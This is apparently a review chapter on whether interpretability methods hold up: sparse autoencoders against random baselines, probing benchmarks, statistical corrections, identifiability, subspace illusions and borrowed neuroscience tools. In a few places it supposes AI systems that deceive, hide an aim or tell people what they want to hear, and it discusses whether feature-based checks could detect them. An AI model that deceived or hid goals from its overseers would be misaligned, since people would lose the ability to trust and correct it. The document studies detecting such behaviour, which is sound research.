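Many NLP researchers once treated attention weights as explanations. In the networks they were studying, each word $i$ had a vector $h_i$ and a weight $a_i$, and the weights added up to 1. The network based its answer on the weighted average

$$c=\sum_i a_i h_i.$$

If a network classified a film review as negative and gave the word "dull" a weight of 0.8, it was natural to say that "dull" explained the classification.

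Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights for the same review that left the prediction almost unchanged. This can happen because these networks mixed information between words before applying attention. In an extreme case, every $h_i$ could already equal the overall verdict $v$, and their weighted average would be $v$ whatever the weights were.

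Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network as it was, and that a single trained network might not be able to produce all those alternative weights. They also compared the original network with a simple baseline that gives every word the same weight. On some datasets the baseline did about as well, so attention wasn't needed there and those datasets were a poor test of it.

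They then put the attention weights from a trained network into a simpler one that processed each word separately. The weights helped the simpler network, and did so more than misleading weights from a network trained to give the same predictions with different attention. Attention had therefore picked out informative words, even though other weights could have led to the same answer. The dispute was partly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible, a question that also applies to newer methods.

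### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave SAEs much the same test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

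- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, but with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with new random numbers in place of a word's embedding every time the word appeared.

To score a feature, one language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. A language model then used the description to judge which of the marked words activated the feature. Researchers often use such scores because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check.

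In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Only the last version, in which the same word was represented differently each time it appeared, scored close to chance. The trained model had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes. This fits a 2023 result from Anthropic, whose researchers found that trained and random one-layer transformers could be told apart by their scores.

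Simple algebra suggests one reason why a random network can look interpretable. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, $h=\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$. If a layer multiplies it by any matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wh=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(W\phi_i).$$

The directions change, but the coefficients $\alpha_i$ stay the same, and nearly all of them are still zero. Text may already have this sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. A random layer can preserve the structure, and an SAE can then find it. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments random networks with such steps still produced sparse-looking outputs.

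A random network does therefore contain something for an SAE to describe, although it isn't anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found a measure that could tell the difference. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the activity that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds only to "manager" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it would if the features were becoming more abstract. In random models the features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. High scores for descriptions had hidden this difference, because "responds to the word 'manager'" is an excellent description of a very simple feature.

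### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest, mainly on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

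Their headline figures show how close these baselines came to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from a test of whether editing features can change one of a model's answers about a city without changing the others, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its residents speak French. Even on this causal test, the trained SAEs scored about the same as the mild baseline.

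That baseline is only partly random, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r+0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The SAE can therefore give each feature a similarity of 0.6 to almost any useful direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a feature could learn a great deal while staying "near" its starting point. Completely freezing the encoder or decoder lowered the scores for reconstruction and for changing facts to about 0.6. The results are better evidence that the usual measures are too easy to satisfy than that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe them as a criticism of the measures.

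They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs nearly always found the common features and missed the rare ones. This would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to rule out deception with a list of features, because a feature connected with deception might rarely be active.

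### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on practical tasks in *AxBench*. For each of four locations in two Gemma 2 models, they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from existing labels for SAE features. The test therefore only used concepts that someone had already claimed to find in SAEs.

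In the detection task, each method had to decide whether a passage contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an ordinary request. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f},$$

with a score of 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the request gets nothing.

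| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts one group's average activations from another's, as Karvonen and Marks did for gender. ReFT-r1, a new method, learned a direction for both tasks from labelled examples. LoRA retrains a model efficiently by adding small matrices to it. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept, and it steered more than five times as well as an SAE by this measure.

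The bag-of-words baseline counts the words in a passage and uses no information from inside the model. It easily beat the ordinary SAE and nearly matched the SAE whose features Wu and colleagues chose with labelled examples. This reflects poorly on SAEs, but it also suggests that the detection task was easy. A language model wrote the passages, and its choice of words often revealed the concept.

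Choosing better features raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels probably caused much of its original failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. But better detection didn't improve steering. The gap was wider for linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

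### Better labels for SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to make SAEs better at steering by relabelling their features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions. They looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and inactive elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

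This is only a partial reversal. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while AxBench had sampled its concepts at random. They also reused LoRA's score from the original benchmark instead of testing it on the new labels. Prompting did better with these simpler labels than it had before, and LoRA might have too.

Their evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that SAE features mostly cause what their labels describe, even when researchers choose the features without first checking their effect on the output. With the new labels, steering with features was nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the text. It still lost to prompting, largely because it made the answers worse in other ways. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

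### Probing in difficult conditions

Linear probes have an advantage over SAEs when labelled data is plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions that might favour SAEs. If a few SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only those features should be less affected by scarce or faulty data.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page or whether one sentence followed from another. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and trained a simple probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly.

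When many methods are tested, one can look best by luck. To avoid this, one study simulated choosing a method by its score on a validation set and then measuring it on new examples. It compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than without them. Some of the SAE probes that scored best on the validation set evidently did worse on new data than the methods they replaced.

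SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in harder conditions either. The researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and introduced random errors into up to half the training examples. They also tested eight tasks on unfamiliar kinds of data, where SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a different language from the training examples. One of the eight features that best separated the English examples was described as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Removing the irrelevant features helped a little on this task.

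In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several early results looked promising, but the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time the researchers worked harder on the baseline. For example, SAEs had revealed misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but ordinary probes found similar problems.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a safety task in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs and took little compute. The result contributed to the team's decision to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

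### What labelled tasks leave out

Several readers of the DeepMind results thought the test was unfair to SAEs. One pointed out that a linear probe trained on good labelled data is close to ideal for finding a concept people have already defined. An SAE loses some information when it reconstructs the activations, so a probe that uses its features starts at a disadvantage. The model's own concept may also differ slightly from "harmful intent" as the dataset defines it. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the dataset but might explain the model better. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour, such as when it would refuse a request.

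Marks, who led the *Sparse Feature Circuits* study, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs have found the right concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent was just the sort of thing a safety tool should detect. He could have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes, but he thought the large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. He also based his judgement on other failed applications and on known flaws in SAEs.

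Supporters of SAEs have a better case when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, while an SAE can suggest concepts that researchers had not thought of. Even critics of SAEs at DeepMind valued them for generating hypotheses. One compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may be useful without being the only correct ones. But in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden aim, Marks and his colleagues found that a simple baseline, searching the training data by meaning, was a good alternative to interpretability.

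Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to unexpected discoveries. He was more interested in problems that people can describe but can't isolate with data. His team meant the *Bias in Bios* experiment, which removed a classifier's gender shortcut without balanced data, as an example. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

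He still thought the argument for it was sound. Deleting words works for gender because English marks it with words such as "she" and "his", but there is no similar list of words to delete if a model has learned to tell people what they want to hear. Another participant doubted that this situation would be common, arguing that researchers could usually create the necessary data if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability. Nobody has settled this disagreement with an experiment on a hard case.

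Better training methods might also help. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that newer SAEs have mostly improved at reconstructing activations, which may be a poor guide to their usefulness. The artificial test showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering very few of the true features.

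### Who ran the tests?

Some of the most damaging evidence against SAEs came from people who had helped develop them or wanted them to succeed. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the MIT-led probing study and their own team's negative report. Both had also worked on Gemma Scope, the large public collection of SAEs that several of the critical studies used.

Of the other tests, Heap and colleagues' came from the University of Bristol, and AxBench came from Stanford computer scientists and Atticus Geiger of the Pr(AI)²R Group, who had helped develop causal abstraction. The AxBench team thanked Nanda for advice on choosing SAE features, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of their work. Open Philanthropy had also supported one of the researchers on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper that helped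 popularize SAEs.

Critics can fairly say that the safety community should have insisted on these tests sooner, since NLP researchers had published control tasks four years before SAEs became popular. Anthropic's comparison with a random transformer in 2023 shows that some safety researchers knew about the problem, but such controls did not become routine. The older communities were also slow. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights about five years after saliency maps for deep networks appeared, and Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity at least three years after NLP researchers began publishing probe studies. Researchers ran comparable tests on SAEs within about two years of SAEs becoming popular.

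## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

A researcher who runs enough tests on a network will get some positive results, even if the network has learned nothing. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs 600 independent tests where there is nothing to find should expect about 600 × 0.05 = 30 significant results. The chance of getting none is $0.95^{600}$, which is less than one in ten trillion.

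### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They tested each small volume of the brain separately, as is standard, and found some that seemed to respond to the photographs. They had left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show what happens without it.

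*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on the randomised BERT model and 300 film-review sentences from its probe test. For each layer, the researchers found the main directions along which the activations varied and checked whether each one correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. With, say, 12 layers and 50 directions in each, that would be 600 tests. Some of the correlations passed the 5% threshold, even though the network was untrained.

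The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 600 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00008, and the researchers did not expect BERT's correlations to remain significant at that level.

Correction doesn't help when an effect is too large to be luck but has nothing to do with learning, as can happen with probes on random networks. The trained network then has to do better than random networks, which is harder than doing better than chance. Suppose a researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network, and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one. The probability of such a result if training made no difference is roughly

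$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If 3 out of 100 copies do as well, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5% threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Comparing trained models with randomised copies changed the results considerably. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomised copies. A third test examined whether a small Pythia model's activations contained the latitude and longitude of places. The input word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. Trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

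BERT could fail this test and still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might have detected that advantage.

### Identifiability

A network can pass the random-network test when the researcher's account of it is wrong, because several accounts may fit the same evidence. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence leaves only one candidate, or one set of equivalent candidates. In statistics, a model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if

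$$\theta\neq\theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta\neq P_{\theta'},$$

which means that different parameters always produce different patterns of data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify them, and measuring the sum more accurately won't help. For the same reason, correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this problem.

One cause is *underspecification*, where the data fit several explanations equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession. It might instead respond to men, which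 would not be a bias. Every training sentence fits both explanations, but a sentence about a male nurse could distinguish them.

The other cause is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose two components of the screening model, A and B, each switch on when an application mentions a gap in employment, and the model rejects the applicant if either is on. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside it and checks that the decisions stay the same. She might also force one component on for an applicant who has no gap, which makes the real model reject him.

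| Proposed circuit | Decisions with the rest switched off | Prediction if A is forced on | Prediction if B is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All correct | Reject | Accept (wrong) |
| B | All correct | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| A and B | All correct | Reject | Reject |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing the components on singles out the right answer, but only because we knew where to intervene. In a large network, a second mechanism may become active only when the first fails. Researchers have switched off components that seemed important and found that the behaviour survived because other components compensated. They call this the *hydra effect*.

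More varied data or tighter limits on what counts as an explanation can reduce underspecification. Overdetermination calls for better-chosen interventions.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's own tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

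Researchers can try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit that reproduces it and then working out what the circuit's parts do. When Méloux and colleagues did this, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Researchers can instead start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and output true if either check succeeds. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so finding one should count against the other. But when Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms, the network passed every interchange test for both, and each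 algorithm matched the network in several places.

The totals may overstate the problem for larger networks. XOR has only four inputs, so an intermediate step can have only 16 patterns of true and false, and a neuron can easily match one by accident. A task with more inputs gives more chances to rule out a false explanation, though a larger network also offers many more candidates. The count also treats the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, when the network may run the algorithm twice.

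A similar conflict exists between the two published studies of group operations that Lan and colleagues cite. Both examined small networks that learn, for example, to combine ways of reordering five cards. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that they use subgroups, which are smaller sets of reorderings in which combining any two gives another in the set. The disagreement is a bad sign for explanations of chatbots, because these networks are tiny and mathematicians understand the task completely.

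### Alignment maps that do the computation

An interchange intervention needs a rule for finding an algorithm's variables in the network. A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often search for an *alignment map*, $\phi$, that translates the activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that stand for the variable and use $\phi^{-1}$ to translate the result back into activations.

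Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm.

The network that adds three digits roughly shows why. Even with random weights, it will usually produce different activations for each of the 1,000 inputs, so a flexible map can work like a lookup table. The map assigns $S = 3$ to the activations for (1, 2, 3). If a researcher changes $S$ to 9, the map does the addition itself and returns activations that make the network answer 12, as long as such activations exist. The network then appears to follow the algorithm.

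Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task from circuit research, in which a model has to give the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When the maps were flexible, language models with random weights passed 100% of the interchange tests. The smallest trained models also matched the algorithm, even though they can't do the task.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. NLP researchers had faced much the same problem with powerful probes. Tiago Pimentel, who argued in 2020 for using the most accurate probe available, is one of Sutter's co-authors.

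They also found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This may help because, if a trained network needs a much simpler map than a random one, the difference is some evidence of what the trained network has learned, much as selectivity is for probes.

### The subspace illusion

Linear methods can also mislead. Researchers often patch a single direction instead of all the activations at a location. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ comes from the original run and $h_s$ from the source run, the patched activations are

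$$h' = h + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose another version of the screening model stores three numbers and computes

$$s = 61 - 20(2h_2 + h_3).$$

The numbers are (1, 0, 1) for an applicant with a gap and (0, 0, 0) for one without. The first number records the gap but doesn't affect the score. The second could affect the score but is always 0. The third does the real work. A researcher now takes an applicant without a gap and patches in values from an applicant with one:

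| What she patches | Resulting activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 61 |
| First number | (1, 0, 0) | 61 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 61 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 41 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 41 |

Patching the direction in the last row lowers the score exactly as a real gap would, but it does so by using the difference in the first number to change the second, which never varies in normal use. From the score alone, she might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent gaps. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

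Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended methods that search for such directions, including one that Atticus Geiger had helped develop. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a search for illusions might reject sound results. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how that team trained and evaluated the directions.

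The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Makelov and colleagues did not think patching directions was inherently unsuitable for interpretability, and looked for additional evidence that could support a result. Wu and colleagues said the examples had helped the field. The arithmetic above shows that an illusion is possible, but not how common illusions are in real models.

A researcher could test the parts of a direction separately. In the example, this exposes the illusion because neither of the first two numbers changes the score by itself. But the parts of a real mechanism can also do little individually, like the GPT-2 neurons whose combined effect on gender bias was many times the sum of their separate effects. So if the parts have little effect separately, the direction may be an illusion, and the researcher should run more tests.

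### The causal ladder

Judea Pearl's *causal ladder* sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs. Consider a chatbot that refuses some requests:

| Rung | Question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can we tell from the activations that the model is about to refuse? | Train a probe |
| Intervention | Does adding a certain direction make refusals more common? | Steer the model on many prompts |
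| Counterfactual | Would the model have answered this particular request if that direction had been inactive? | Rerun the prompt without it, and state what else stays fixed |

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes refusals more common, researchers have a way to control the model, but they haven't shown that it "has a refusal variable". The direction may mix refusal with other concepts or be one of several that work. Researchers would also need to check that adding the direction works on other kinds of prompt and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

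Researchers can study a counterfactual by rerunning a model on the same prompt with one direction removed, but they still have to decide what else to hold fixed. If later layers would compensate for the removal, the measured effect depends on whether the experiment holds their activations fixed.

### An audit of 186 claims

In a 2026 pilot audit, researchers used the ladder to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. They placed "correlates with" on the lowest rung, "causally affects" on the middle one and "encodes" or "the circuit" on the highest. In the main set of ratings, 53.5% of the claims could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. Typically, a paper used activation patching and called the result "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

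Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of ratings with human oversight, following written rules and worked examples. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims from a standard prompt. The share they rated as too strong ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 42% as too strong this time, more than 11 percentage points lower than in its earlier ratings.

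The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the claim's rung, below the researchers' target of 0.6. All seven models agreed about whether a claim was too strong in only 48% of cases. Even full agreement wouldn't prove the models right, since they learned from much of the same text. A human-led check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

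The rating rules are also debatable. They put "encodes" on the top rung, while the same researchers' checklist for authors puts it on the bottom one. Many people in the field use the word to mean only that a probe can read a property. The raters also treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that the field lacks agreed words for different strengths of evidence. It doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong, and the researchers warn against using it that way.

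### Proposed standards

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for three properties that a circuit should have:

- The circuit preserves the model's behaviour when it works alone.
- The behaviour is localised in the circuit, so the rest of the model can't produce it.
- The circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts.

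Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, came close to the ideal. Circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

Researchers can understand a network correctly and still get a poor result. In the example with components A and B, A alone preserves the behaviour, but B can do the same job without A, so the behaviour isn't localised in A. The circuit containing both is localised but not minimal, because either part is enough. No circuit has all three properties, even though we know exactly how the network works.

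Lee and colleagues propose broader standards for interpretability claims:

- **Falsifiable:** An intervention could prove the claim wrong, and the researcher says what result would do so.
- **Reproducible:** The same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on different data. In one case they cite, a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.
- **Predictive:** The explanation identifies inputs that will cause trouble before anyone has seen the model fail on them.

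Prediction is especially useful for choosing between explanations that fit all the existing data. The XOR network had only four possible inputs, so nobody could test its explanations on a new input. But researchers can always give a language model new inputs, and two explanations that agreed on the old inputs may disagree on the new ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations they can't rule out, instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For example, before anyone forced the components on, the correct report about A and B would have been that either was enough. The paper also answers the objection that such checks require too much computation for large models. Several of the random comparisons need at most one run of the network, and none requires retraining it.

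### Room for exploratory work

Strict standards could discourage researchers from reporting early findings. Someone who notices an unusual neuron may not yet have a hypothesis to test, and she may never report it if she has to rule out every rival explanation first. Lan and colleagues, who want the field to audit its results, still think it was good for a new field to begin without fixed rules. They recommend minimal guidelines that people can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The proposals in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* don't apply to exploratory work.

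But an early account can become standard before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Induction heads were already the field's best-known circuit when causal scrubbing showed that the usual explanation was incomplete. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could publish exploratory findings freely if they describe them as associations or possibilities, but they would need to meet the stricter standards before calling something "the circuit" or before a company relied on the finding to release a model.

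## What has computational neuroscience given to AI interpretability?

Neuroscientists were studying networks of neurons long before large artificial ones existed, and interpretability researchers have adopted many of their methods. At an AI workshop at New York University in March 2023, speakers talked about "ablation" and "probing" much as brain researchers would, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* Sparse autoencoders developed from sparse coding, which also came from neuroscience. Neuroscience has also given the field several cautionary examples, including the dead salmon scan.

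### Tuning and lesions

Neuroscientists find out what a neuron responds to by showing an animal many stimuli, such as bars at different angles, and recording how often the neuron fires for each. A graph of these firing rates is the neuron's *tuning curve*. A neuron that responds much more to some stimuli than to others is *selective*. Researchers applied the same method to artificial networks and found units selective for cat faces in images and for sentiment in text.

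Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class of input that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 6/10, or 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

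Tuning shows what a neuron's activity correlates with, but not what would happen without the neuron. To find that out, neuroscientists study *lesions*, which are areas of damage, or temporarily silence neurons. The equivalent in an artificial network is ablation, which usually means setting a unit's activation to zero.

Lesioning a network is most informative when disabling different units impairs different tasks. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units harmed its recognition of faces but not objects, and disabling others did the reverse. If only face recognition had suffered, the reason might have been that faces were the harder task. Damage to an early layer harmed both tasks equally, so the specialisation seemed to occur deeper in the network.

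### Representational similarity analysis

A brain and a network have different numbers of neurons, and no neuron in one corresponds to a particular neuron in the other. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids this problem by comparing distances. Suppose a researcher shows three pictures to an animal and to a network, and records two neurons and three units:

| Picture | Neurons (spikes per second) | Units (activation) |
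|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7, 2 | 2, 6, 2 |
| Dog | 2, 2 | 1, 4, 0 |
| Car | 2, 14 | 5, 0, 2 |

She then calculates how far apart each pair of pictures is within each system, using the ordinary formula for distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}.$$

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 12 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 13 | 6.7 |

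Finally, she correlates the two lists of distances. Both are in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. But three distances can be ordered in only six ways, so this would happen by chance one time in six. With 20 pictures there would be 190 distances, and a high correlation would be much less likely to arise by chance.

The same calculation can compare two networks, or two layers of one network. But a high score doesn't show that two systems work in the same way. Rotating all of a network's activations changes the tuning of individual units but leaves every distance the same. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) cites a study of recurrent networks in which these distances depended partly on features unrelated to what the networks were doing. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung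 (2023) also found limits to what such scores reveal about a system's architecture.

### Populations and trajectories

Information can be spread across neurons that are each only weakly selective. Suppose two units in the screening model have activations of (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) for three applicants with a gap in employment, and (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) for three without. Each unit has a selectivity of only 1/3, and an activation of 1 or 2 could come from either group. But the first activation minus the second is always 1 for applicants with a gap and −1 for the others.

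*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read details of an animal's task from the remaining population after excluding the selective neurons. Neuroscientists therefore study *population geometry*, the shapes and directions that activity forms across many neurons. In one influential account of object recognition, the brain's visual areas gradually "untangle" the responses to different objects until they are easy to separate.

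*Dynamical systems analysis* adds time. In a recurrent network, where activations feed back into the network, the next state depends on the current one and the input:

$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x_t).$$

Researchers look for *fixed points*, which are states that stay the same once the input has stopped, and check whether nearby states move towards them or away. For example, suppose a single unit follows the rule $h_{t+1}=\tanh(2h_t)$. If a brief input leaves the unit at 0.1, its value goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96. If the input leaves it at −0.1, its value settles near −0.96. The unit therefore stores whether the input was positive or negative.

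Researchers have found a more complicated memory of this kind in mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. This pattern soon recovered when researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other.

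This method is easiest to apply to recurrent networks. Most current language models pass data forward through their layers without looping back, so researchers must decide what counts as a step in time.

### Marr's three levels

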